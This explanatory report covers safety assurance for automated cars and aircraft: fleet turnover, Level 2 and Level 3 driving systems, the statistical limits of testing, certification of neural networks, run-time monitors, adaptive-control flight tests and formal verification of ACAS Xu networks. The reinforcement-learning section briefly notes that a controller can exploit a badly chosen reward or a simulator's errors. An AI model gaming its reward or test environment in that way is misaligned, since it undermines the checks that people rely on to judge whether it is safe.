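The delay would make little difference to HLDI's count, since NHTSA says AEB is already standard on almost all new light vehicles, but it would affect how well those systems have to perform. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so a two-year delay would mean about 32 million more vehicles sold without having to meet the standard, many of which would still be on the road in the 2050s.

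Such delays are common at NHTSA. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 the agency had completed six, all of them late. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

### How long the fleet takes to turn over

If the fleet stays the same size and every car lasts equally long, the average age of 12.8 years implies a lifetime of twice that, or 25.6 years. A feature that is in every new car from today, but in no older car, would then reach half of the fleet after 12.8 years and 95% after 24.3 years.

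Real cars do not all last equally long. At the other extreme, the same fraction of cars of every age leaves the road each year. An average age of 12.8 years then implies a yearly loss of 1 in 12.8, and the share of the fleet with the feature after *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/12.8)

In this case, adoption reaches half of the fleet after 8.9 years but takes 38 years to reach 95%, because a few very old cars survive. The American fleet lies between the two cases. Annual sales suggest that its time to reach half is close to the shorter of the two. About 290 million light vehicles are on the road and 16 million are sold a year, so carmakers need about nine years to sell enough vehicles for half of the fleet.

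HLDI forecasts that stability control will spread slightly faster than in either case, with 95% of registered vehicles having it available in 2034, 23 years after it became compulsory. But about a quarter already had it available in 2011, and a feature starting from zero would take longer.

A recession slows fleet turnover only slightly. In 2020 HLDI calculated what would happen if new registrations fell and recovered as they had between 2007 and 2012, including a 42% drop in one year. The date at which stability control would reach 95% moved from 2033 to 2035.

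Driver-assistance features can be much more common on new cars than in the whole fleet in the same year. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of carmakers and the US government, found that ten of 14 such features were on more than half of new cars in the 2023 model year (*Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Continue to Expand, New Report Shows*, 2024). Of the features HLDI tracked that year, only rear cameras were on more than half of registered vehicles.

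### Adaptive cruise control and lane centring

Adaptive cruise control adds a distance sensor to ordinary cruise control and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front. Lane centring steers the car along its lane. The industry classes the combination as Level 2 automation, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

Nine years after its first sale, this combination was more widespread than stability control had been at the same age. It was standard on 23% of new models and optional on 31%, compared with 23% and 14% for stability control, and it was available on 12% of registered vehicles, compared with 7%. Yet HLDI does not expect it to reach 95% until after 2050. One reason is that no American rule requires lane centring, whereas stability control became compulsory. Many buyers also decline the option, and only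 5% of registered vehicles had the combination in 2023. In its 2025 update, HLDI expects 24% by 2029.

The safety evidence for these functions is less clear than for AEB. Axios reports HLDI's finding that cars with AEB had 13% fewer property damage claims. Cars with a larger package that included adaptive cruise control, more advanced braking and lane departure prevention had up to 39% fewer, but the effect of adaptive cruise control cannot be isolated from that figure. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, contributed to two fatal crashes.

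### Cars that drive themselves in traffic jams

In Level 3 automation, drivers may look away from the road but must take over when the system alerts them. The first international rule for such systems was UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in June 2020. It covered automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must stop itself.

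The regulation normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins that stop, and the car has to keep driving safely in the meantime. In ten seconds it travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, so at the higher speed it has to detect problems much further ahead. A Level 2 car can leave a sudden problem to the driver, who is already supposed to be watching.

Honda put the first Level 3 car on the road. Japan approved its system under national law in November 2020, and Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with it from March 2021, but soon stopped making the model. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot received the first approval under Regulation 157 in Germany in December 2021, about 18 months after countries adopted the regulation. This was a far shorter wait than for the fly-by-wire Bell 525. Customers could order Drive Pilot from May 2022. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated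 driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced a second German system, Personal Pilot L3, which went on sale in 2024.

Both systems worked only under narrow conditions. Drive Pilot worked on approved German motorways in good weather, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. In the United States it worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. The American version also needed daylight, clear weather and a car to follow, according to ArenaEV. BMW's system cost €5,110. It could drive in the dark at up to 60 km/h, but not in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C, according to BMWBlog.

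There are no reliable sales figures for the two German systems, but sales were evidently low. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW offered its system only on the 7 Series and Mercedes only on the S-Class and EQS, at a high extra price. S&P Global (2026) describes such systems as "niche, low-volume technology demonstrators".

BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series in 2026. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, and S&P Global expected it to do the same with the EQS. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, before putting it on sale. But Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

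### Why supervised systems are spreading instead

Regulation explains part of the retreat from Level 3. Since January 2023, Regulation 157 has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes, but S&P Global found that only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had written these changes into national law. In the United States, a carmaker has to deal with each state separately. But in Germany, where the law allowed 130 km/h, the fastest approved car was limited to 95 km/h, so cost and the difficulty of the task seem to have mattered more there.

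A Level 3 car needs more equipment than a Level 2 car because nobody is ready to take over at once if something breaks. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes would have to add fully redundant steering, braking and power to make its newest Level 2 system Level 3. The maker also takes on liability while the system is driving. In return, customers in 2022 got a car that drove itself in slow motorway traffic in good weather.

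Level 2 systems offer more than Level 3 systems for less money. BMW's allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the top speed of the Level 3 system it replaced. On 20 November 2026, Mercedes announced German approval for a Level 2 system that can follow a whole navigation route, including city junctions and traffic lights. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reports that the approval came under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems the driver has to supervise. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich will get the system first, from December, and general sales in Germany should begin in the first half of 2027.

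S&P Global expects Level 2 systems of this kind to spread much faster than Level 3 until at least 2030. It also expects cheaper sensors and end-to-end learned driving, in which one trained model handles most of the task, to make later Level 3 cars easier to sell.

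## How much safety testing can prove, and why neural networks strain the rules

Cars crash often enough for insurers to measure how much automatic braking helps, but the worst airliner failures are too rare to measure in testing. Regulators therefore approve conventional flight software based on evidence about how engineers wrote and checked it, and much of that evidence does not exist for a neural network.

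### The one-in-a-billion target

The FAA allows each catastrophic failure condition on an airliner an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is a particular loss or malfunction, such as an elevator moving on its own.

The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave all systems together a limit of one in ten million. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

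Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, even at a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The FAA also treats the number as only part of the evidence. It doesn't allow a design in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability.

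### The rule of three

If failures occur at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of flying *T* hours without one is

e^(−*rT*)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, engineers need a test so long that a system failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of getting through it. Setting e^(−*rT*) equal to 0.05 gives *rT* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

*T* ≈ 3/*r*

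Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the FAA's limits for the three most serious classes of failure. It compares ten test aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, with 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure class | Highest permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Ten test aircraft | 10,000 airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 years | 4 days |
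| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,000 years | 1 year |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 300,000 years | 100 years |

The Bell 525 flew a little over 3,000 hours in its test programme. Even with no failures, those hours would support only a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 hours. The rule also assumes that nothing fails during testing. After one failure, the hours required rise to about 4.7/*r*, and if engineers change the software to correct the fault, they strictly have to start counting again.

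### What this means for software

In 1993, Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic to flight computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran day and night, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

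The two NASA researchers also examined a possible shortcut, the "reliability growth model", which uses the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs to predict how it will perform after more repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% after programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

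Running several separately written versions does not solve the problem either. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. No feasible experiment can show that very reliable programs fail independently, although an experiment like Knight and Leveson's can show that unreliable ones do not.

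Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, should put the probability of its surviving another *t* hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million more. To justify more confidence, the observer needs other evidence, such as the developer's record. But if a developer's method has succeeded in all *n* past projects, the same reasoning gives the next project a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so even after ten successes in ten projects, the next has one chance in twelve of failing.

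Cheap computing has since weakened part of this argument. If 10,000 processors each simulated flights at 100 times real speed, they would complete three billion hours in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible, but argue that the main doubt is then whether engineers can trust the simulator and the program that judges each output. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a condition that would cause a crash, running it longer does not reduce that chance.

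### What this means for cars

The target for cars is easier, but still too hard to demonstrate by test driving before sale. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive before their safety could be compared with that record. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

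| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur in testing | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance that the test detects it | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

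Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, human driving results in about one death per 3.7 million hours. That is roughly 270 times the rate that aviation permits for one catastrophic failure condition, so a large fleet of cars can collect evidence that a fleet of airliners cannot. Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the first 275 million miles in six weeks. The robotaxi company Waymo has been building such a record in service, but a regulator or a company has to let the cars onto the road before that record exists.

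### How DO-178C avoids measuring a failure rate

Aviation regulators dealt with the problem by excluding software faults from the one-in-a-billion target, an exclusion Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993. DO-178C instead requires a chain of checks from each requirement to the finished code.

A requirement might limit the rudder to 10 degrees of movement at speeds above 250 knots. Engineers refine it until a programmer can turn it into a few lines of code, and reviewers record which lines implement which requirement. Testers then write tests from the requirement, for example at 249, 250 and 251 knots. While the tests run, a tool records which statements the computer executes. If no test reaches a statement, the testers missed a case, someone forgot to write down a requirement, or the program contains code nobody asked for. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a compound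 decision can change the outcome by itself.

These checks support a claim that the program has no dangerous faults, rather than measuring how often it fails. Software without faults does not fail. Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence for a "probability of perfection", and it can support a strong safety claim. A failure rate of one in a billion per hour gives the fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of a failure in 30 years. If an assessor is 90% sure that the software contains no fault that could cause that failure, the chance is also at most 10%, however often a faulty version would fail. The two claims are not equivalent, because a faulty program could fail repeatedly until someone corrected it.

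Critics doubt that the checks justify so much confidence. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence of how well its recommended practices work. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable often turn out to be wrong. The regulators' best answer is the record of airliners in service. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era numbers because aircraft designed under them and the agency's other safeguards have been acceptably safe, but people wrote the software in those aircraft line by line.

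### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose engineers replace the rudder program with a small network that takes airspeed, pedal position and four other measurements and outputs a rudder angle. The code is a short loop that multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the products, replaces negative totals with zero and passes the results to the next layer.

The first problem is writing the requirements. The team can still write down the 10-degree limit and test it, but the rest of the desired behaviour is specified through thousands of examples of good rudder use. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written requirements.

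Reviewers can trace the short loop of code that evaluates the network to a requirement, but no requirement explains why one weight is 0.31 and another −2.7. Changing either weight could alter the rudder angle at every speed.

Measuring coverage no longer reveals unintended behaviour in a neural network, because every input passes through the whole network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. A network with random weights might produce an equally good coverage report, even though the aircraft would be impossible to fly.

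The weights in a neural network are harder to interpret than the tables of numbers in conventional programs, such as the fuel schedule in an engine control. Each table entry affects only the conditions near it, so an engineer can plot the table and see what each entry does. A weight's effect is not confined to a small range of conditions in this way.

The problem is smaller when a network imitates something engineers already understand. A network that compresses the ACAS X table can be wrong only where it departs from the table, so the table serves as its requirement. A network that detects other aircraft in camera images has no such reference.

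Losing the claim that the software is free of faults matters more than losing any one check. Developers expect a trained network to make some errors, and they measure how many. An assessor can't be 90% sure that a network has no faults when its test results list them. The safety argument must then rely on failure rates again, so the rule of three applies. EASA reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI built from explicit knowledge, which avoids the problem.

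### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's main answer is learning assurance. The developer must show, through planned and systematic work, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and handles inputs that were not in its training data.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. EASA developed this process with Daedalean, a Swiss company. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, apply it to a camera system that detects other aircraft:

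1. Engineers write the system's requirements, including its operating domain.
2. They collect and label images and divide them into sets for training, validation and final testing.
3. They choose the measures of performance and the types of network to try.
4. They train networks and use the validation set to pick the best.
5. They evaluate the chosen network on the test set, which it has never seen.
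6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that its accuracy has survived and that it runs fast enough.
7. They check independently that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
8. They verify the complete system against the requirements from the first step.

A team can easily spoil the fifth step by trying many networks on the test set and keeping the best. Some of that network's success will be luck, so its score will overstate how well it would do on new images. The sixth step is necessary because developers train the network on powerful computers and often simplify it to fit the computer on board.

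Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the draft industry standard, which follows the same process, puts too much emphasis on development and too little on the trained model that will fly. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model itself, including its expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the finished system meets them. Littlewood and Strigini's formula supports the FAA's concern, because it gives the next project only an even chance of success when no projects have been completed with the method.

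The development process can catch errors that a test of the finished model would miss. If the same people mislabelled distant aircraft as birds in both the training and test images, the network would score well and still be dangerous. Process and product evidence therefore work best together, but the industry had few examples of either to follow. In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) compared existing guides with the learning assurance objectives drafted for the new standard and found that only three guides covered more than half of the objectives.

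### Complete data

The data have to partly replace written requirements, so the FAA expects them to cover the whole range of valid inputs. This is feasible for the rudder network, because ten values for each of its six inputs make a million combinations, which a computer can run through quickly. It is impossible for a network that reads camera images, because even a tiny image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs.

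Developers of vision systems therefore try to cover operating conditions instead of every possible pixel pattern. They might list distance, light, weather, background and type of aircraft, and collect images for every combination. But the list includes only what the developers thought of, so a team that never considered low sun on wet tarmac will not notice that it has no such images.

Written requirements can also miss conditions, as the A320 crash at Warsaw showed. The software's designers had not foreseen that kind of landing, but the software followed its rules, and investigators could read those rules and explain the result. A neural network will still produce an output in conditions its training data didn't cover, but nobody may be able to predict that output. A narrow operating domain reduces this risk because there are fewer conditions to overlook.

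### Bounds on generalisation

EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on the ones used in development. The simplest limit comes from a test set. If a network gets a fraction *ê* of *n* independent test cases wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is no more than

*ê* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With a million test cases, the second term is about 0.12%. If the network made no errors in those tests, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of three in a million.

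An error rate of three in a million images is good for a vision network but far too high for an airliner. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the system could misread an image about every nine hours. Butler and Finelli's flight computer, which also handles ten inputs a second, must fail no more than about three times in 10¹⁵ inputs. Theorists can also derive upper limits on the error rate from the training data and the complexity of the network, but for large networks these limits are often above 100% and so rule nothing out.

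Misreading one image need not cause an accident, because a conventional program can combine the results from many images and ignore one that differs from the rest. Consecutive images are alike, however, which limits the benefit. If glare hides an aircraft in one image, it will probably hide it in the next twenty.

Every such limit also assumes that the inputs in service come from the same mix of conditions as the test cases. Testing a network over Switzerland in summer does not guarantee its performance over Norway in winter. Cima and colleagues accept this and make any performance guarantee conditional on the system checking whether its inputs still resemble those used in development.

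### Robustness tests

In a robustness test, engineers change an input slightly and measure how much the output changes. They may add noise to a sensor reading, blur an image or simulate dirt on the lens. If the rudder command jumps by eight degrees when the measured airspeed changes by one knot, they have found a fault that could go unnoticed in an average error rate.

Engineers can test only some disturbances around some inputs, and a dangerous combination may lie between the ones they test. For conventional physical designs, they can often test at the extremes and assume that milder conditions are safer. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers cannot rely on this assumption for software, because software fails under specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of any one stress.

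For a small network, engineers can prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region, not just the inputs they tested. However, they can only prove properties they have written down precisely. They can specify that a rudder command must stay within 10 degrees, but they cannot write a formula that defines which images contain an aircraft.

### Letting a monitor carry the safety claim

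With a run-time monitor, the developer does not have to prove that the network is safe. The monitor is a simple, conventionally approved program that monitors the learned controller and switches to a safe fallback when the system is about to cross a limit. Train protection systems monitor automatic train operation in the same way.

Suppose a learned controller flies a small drone that must stay above 50 metres. The monitor continually calculates how much height a recovery would need. If the drone is descending at speed *v*, the fallback takes *t* seconds to respond and then pulls up with acceleration *a*, the height lost is

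*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone loses 5 metres during the delay and 10 while stopping, or 15 in total. The monitor therefore takes over at 65 metres. At 20 metres per second, it must take over at 100 metres. Engineers can trace and test every part of this program, and it works the same way whatever the network's weights are.

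If the network would break the limit once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail once in a million takeovers, the drone goes below 50 metres once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by flying the whole system would take about three billion hours without a breach. Testing the parts separately takes about 3,000 hours of flight without a takeover and three million successful takeovers, most of which could be simulated.

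That multiplication assumes that the network and the monitor fail independently. If both use the same altimeter and it reads 30 metres too high, the network may fly too low while the monitor detects no error. The FAA warns that independence may not exist in practice and calls for specific studies of shared causes of failure. Designers can use separate sensors, power supplies and computers, which are familiar protections. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that separate systems also tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and extra hardware does not prevent that.

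A second sensor helps only if someone can write a check that uses it. To catch a network that overlooks an approaching aircraft, a monitor would need its own way of finding aircraft. Luettig and colleagues met a milder form of this problem with the network that identifies cabin lamps. They added a second network that compresses each set of electrical measurements and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. A poor reconstruction suggests that the device is unlike anything in the training data, so the system refuses to classify it. The check is useful, but it is also a trained network, so the developer has to find evidence that it is reliable.

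The fallback also has to be safe, which is harder to arrange for an airliner a few metres above the runway than for a train that can stop. A cautious monitor may take over so often that the learned controller brings little benefit. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system for it from the start. On that view, developers should choose tasks with a clear limit and a safe fallback, and leave other tasks for later.

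Regulators have not accepted the monitor as a general way around their limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not lower a network's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. A developer will probably have to show that the monitor prevents the harm from each hazard.

### Reinforcement learning and learning in service

Most of these fixes assume supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, an assessor has no labelled examples to inspect. The reward takes the place of the requirement, and a badly chosen reward can produce unsafe behaviour that scores well. For example, a drone rewarded only for saving energy might learn to fly very close to the 50-metre limit.

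The data also depend on the controller. A drone that learns to fly lower meets different winds and obstacles, so data collected from an earlier version may be of little use for judging the new one. Since training usually takes place in a simulator, the controller can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and testing it in the same simulator would not reveal this.

Once developers freeze the weights, a controller trained by reinforcement learning is as fixed as a supervised one, and engineers can fly it, test its robustness and put a monitor around it. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to argue that the training was sound, but it does not change how many failure-free hours the finished controller needs.

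Learning in service does change that. If 10,000 airliners shared a controller that updated itself every month, each version would fly 2.5 million hours before it was replaced. Even a month without failures would support only a claim of about one failure in 800,000 hours. If every aircraft learned separately, a version that stayed fixed for a year would accumulate only 3,000 hours.

Supporters of learning in service can argue that most updates are small improvements, so the record of earlier versions should still count. Littlewood and Strigini considered the same argument for bug fixes and found that it requires strong evidence that the fix introduced no new fault, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. A monitor is a better answer because its limits can stay fixed while the controller changes, but it protects only against the hazards that engineers designed it to detect.

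## Flight tests and mathematical verification of neural network controllers

Engineers have flown aircraft with controllers that learned during flight, within limits that kept the controllers' mistakes small. In December 1998, a neural network helped to control the X-36, an uncrewed research aircraft, while its operators simulated damage. Twenty-eight years later, no airliner has a neural network in its flight controls, whereas fly-by-wire took only 16 years to get from the F-8 to the A320 airliner.

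The flight tests showed that neural networks can control aircraft, but they produced far too few flying hours to estimate how often such controllers fail. Other researchers have turned to mathematics instead and can now prove some properties of small controllers, though each proof covers only the property they specified.

### The X-36

An adaptive controller changes its own settings in flight. The X-15, an American rocket plane, had an adaptive controller that did not use a neural network. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky consider the programme largely a success except for the crash of 15 November 1967, which killed the pilot. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues link the crash to a decline in research on adaptive control.

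Interest in adaptive control revived in the 1990s because it might save a damaged aircraft. Engineers cannot write a control law for every way an aircraft might break, but a controller that learns might find a suitable one in flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid Boeing to test this on the X-36, a remotely piloted, tailless jet 19 feet long that was unstable in pitch and yaw. According to NASA's *X-36 Tailless Fighter Agility Research Aircraft*, the aircraft made 31 flights in 1997 and two more with neural network software in December 1998.

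The network ran alongside the original control laws. The team simulated several control surface failures, and each time the software compensated well enough for the aircraft to fly safely. A typical X-36 flight lasted 35 to 45 minutes, so these two flights provided about an hour and a half of evidence, all of it from failures that the team had chosen.

### The F-15 that learned in flight

NASA next tested neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter with a pilot on board. Engineers trained the first network on wind-tunnel data to estimate how the aircraft would respond in different flight conditions, and then froze its weights. A conventional control program used these estimates to adjust its settings. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) reports 15 flights with this network in spring 1999.

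A version that corrected the estimates in flight followed in 2003. But Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) write in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* that the flight controls did not make full use of what it learned. NASA did not let learning networks change the F-15's commands directly until 2006, two years later than planned.

In this design, a conventional controller calculated how to make the aircraft respond like a healthy F-15. Three networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added a correction when the real response differed. Each network multiplied its inputs *b* by weights *w* and added the results:

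correction = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …

While the aircraft flew, each weight changed at the rate

−*G*(*zb* + *L*|*z*|*w*)

where *z* measures the error in the aircraft's response, *G* sets the speed of learning and *L* pulls the weight back towards zero. The networks had 6, 7 and 10 inputs, so the whole system learned only 23 weights. It was still "learning AI" in the FAA's terms, the kind for which the agency has no approval method.

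The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, so the engineers put a monitor called a floating limiter between them and the flight controls. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe it in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. If a correction went beyond fixed outer limits, the monitor immediately switched the research system off. Within those limits, a narrower window slowly followed the correction. This let through small, fast changes and large, gradual ones, such as those that might follow damage. If the correction moved too fast for the window, the monitor slowed it down, and if this persisted, it switched the system off. The pilot also had three ways to disengage the system.

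Two pilots rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 over eight flights. To simulate one kind of damage, engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards (small wings ahead of the main ones) moved. The networks generally helped with pitch, but one pilot found sideways control worse. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that learning improved the stability margins with this simulated damage, but the networks' weights kept changing for as long as the pilot manoeuvred.

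The other simulated failure froze the left half of the horizontal tail. With the surface stuck in its normal position, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without the networks and 5 with them. One pilot's rating worsened from 4 to 7. The aircraft had become prone to pilot-induced oscillation, the problem NASA had met on the F-8.

Burken and colleagues traced much of the trouble to one type of network input, which was so closely related to the error signal that its weight tended to grow in one direction. This made the controller react more and more strongly. A delay of about 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network computer and the flight computer made the problem worse. The aircraft oscillated, and the oscillation produced more errors for the network to learn from.

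The engineers removed that input, slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres and made unused weights shrink. With the same failure, the average rating improved to 3, and the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second to 7. These averages come from very few ratings, and Burken and colleagues wanted more before drawing firm conclusions.

The tests also weakened the case for adaptive control in unexpected emergencies. The engineers had to tune the system extensively in simulators, which Bomben and colleagues thought contradicted "the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The F-15 retired in January 2009. According to Emami and colleagues, NASA used its next project to look for adaptive controllers that were easier to understand and verify.

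### Guided bombs

Adaptive control reached military production in guided bombs. Calise's *Research in Neural Network Based Adaptive Control* describes work in 2000 on a neural autopilot for a family of bombs. A single design would steer several types without accurate wind-tunnel data for each, saving money. In simulations it performed at least as well as existing autopilots, and drop tests were to follow.

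The American Automatic Control Council's *Kevin Wise* page credits Wise, a Boeing engineer, with leading the development of adaptive controllers that flew on the X-36 and on JDAM bombs and are "now being used in production". JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) also lists JDAM among the uses of adaptive control. Neither source identifies the production version as a neural network, so it may use another adaptive method.

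The distinction matters less than it seems because the F-15's networks were only weighted sums. Even a neural network autopilot for a bomb would be a weak precedent for airliners, since a bomb carries no people and flies only once.

### The X-62A

The US Air Force later gave trained networks much more control. Developers used reinforcement learning in simulated dogfights to train agents for the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The agents first flew the real aircraft in December 2022. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by DARPA, the US military's research agency, puts the time from simulation to flight at less than three years.

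The aircraft made 21 test flights by September 2023. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and then fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme.

Two pilots on board monitored the AI agents and could disengage them. They never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), but officials declined to say how often the agents won. By the rule of three, 21 flights without a takeover support only the claim that pilots would need to intervene on fewer than about one flight in seven. Even this claim overstates the evidence, because the team kept changing the software.

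The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that a team can alter an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. The aircraft's automatic safety system makes such rapid changes possible. On the F-8, changes to the onboard software took weeks.

The laboratory's announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes machine learning as "historically prohibited" because of its risk and the lack of independent control. This overlooks the X-36 flights that the laboratory itself commissioned, although the neural networks on those flights only assisted a conventional controller.

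The Air Force wants to use the results in uncrewed combat aircraft and expects to field more than a thousand of them within a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The armed forces approve their own aircraft, so these could enter service without any civil regulator accepting the evidence.

### How a solver checks a network

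Formal verification can cover every input in a stated range, not just those that a flight test happens to meet. Suppose a tiny network sets a rudder angle from airspeed alone, and the angle must never exceed 10 degrees. Let *x* run from 0 at the lowest speed to 1 at the highest. The network has two neurons,

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, 1 − 3*x*)

and its output is

angle = 6 + 3*h*₁ + 2*h*₂

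Neither neuron can exceed 1, so the angle cannot exceed 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 degrees. That limit is too loose to prove that the angle never exceeds 10 degrees, so the solver splits the speeds into two halves. In the lower half *h*₁ is always 0, so the angle is at most 8 degrees. In the upper half *h*₂ is always 0, so the angle is at most 9 degrees. The two halves cover every speed, which proves the 10-degree limit.

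In larger networks, the solver can also split on whether a neuron's output is zero or positive. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of these states, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known test of this method used ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its table of scores took up about 2 gigabytes even after engineers had thinned it out. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance and direction of another aircraft, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

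In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published a solver called Reluplex and used it on these networks. Each had 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. The table gives four of the ten properties they tested.

| Required behaviour | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours in total |
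| "Clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| No strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | No answer in the time allowed | – |
| After a weak left turn, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

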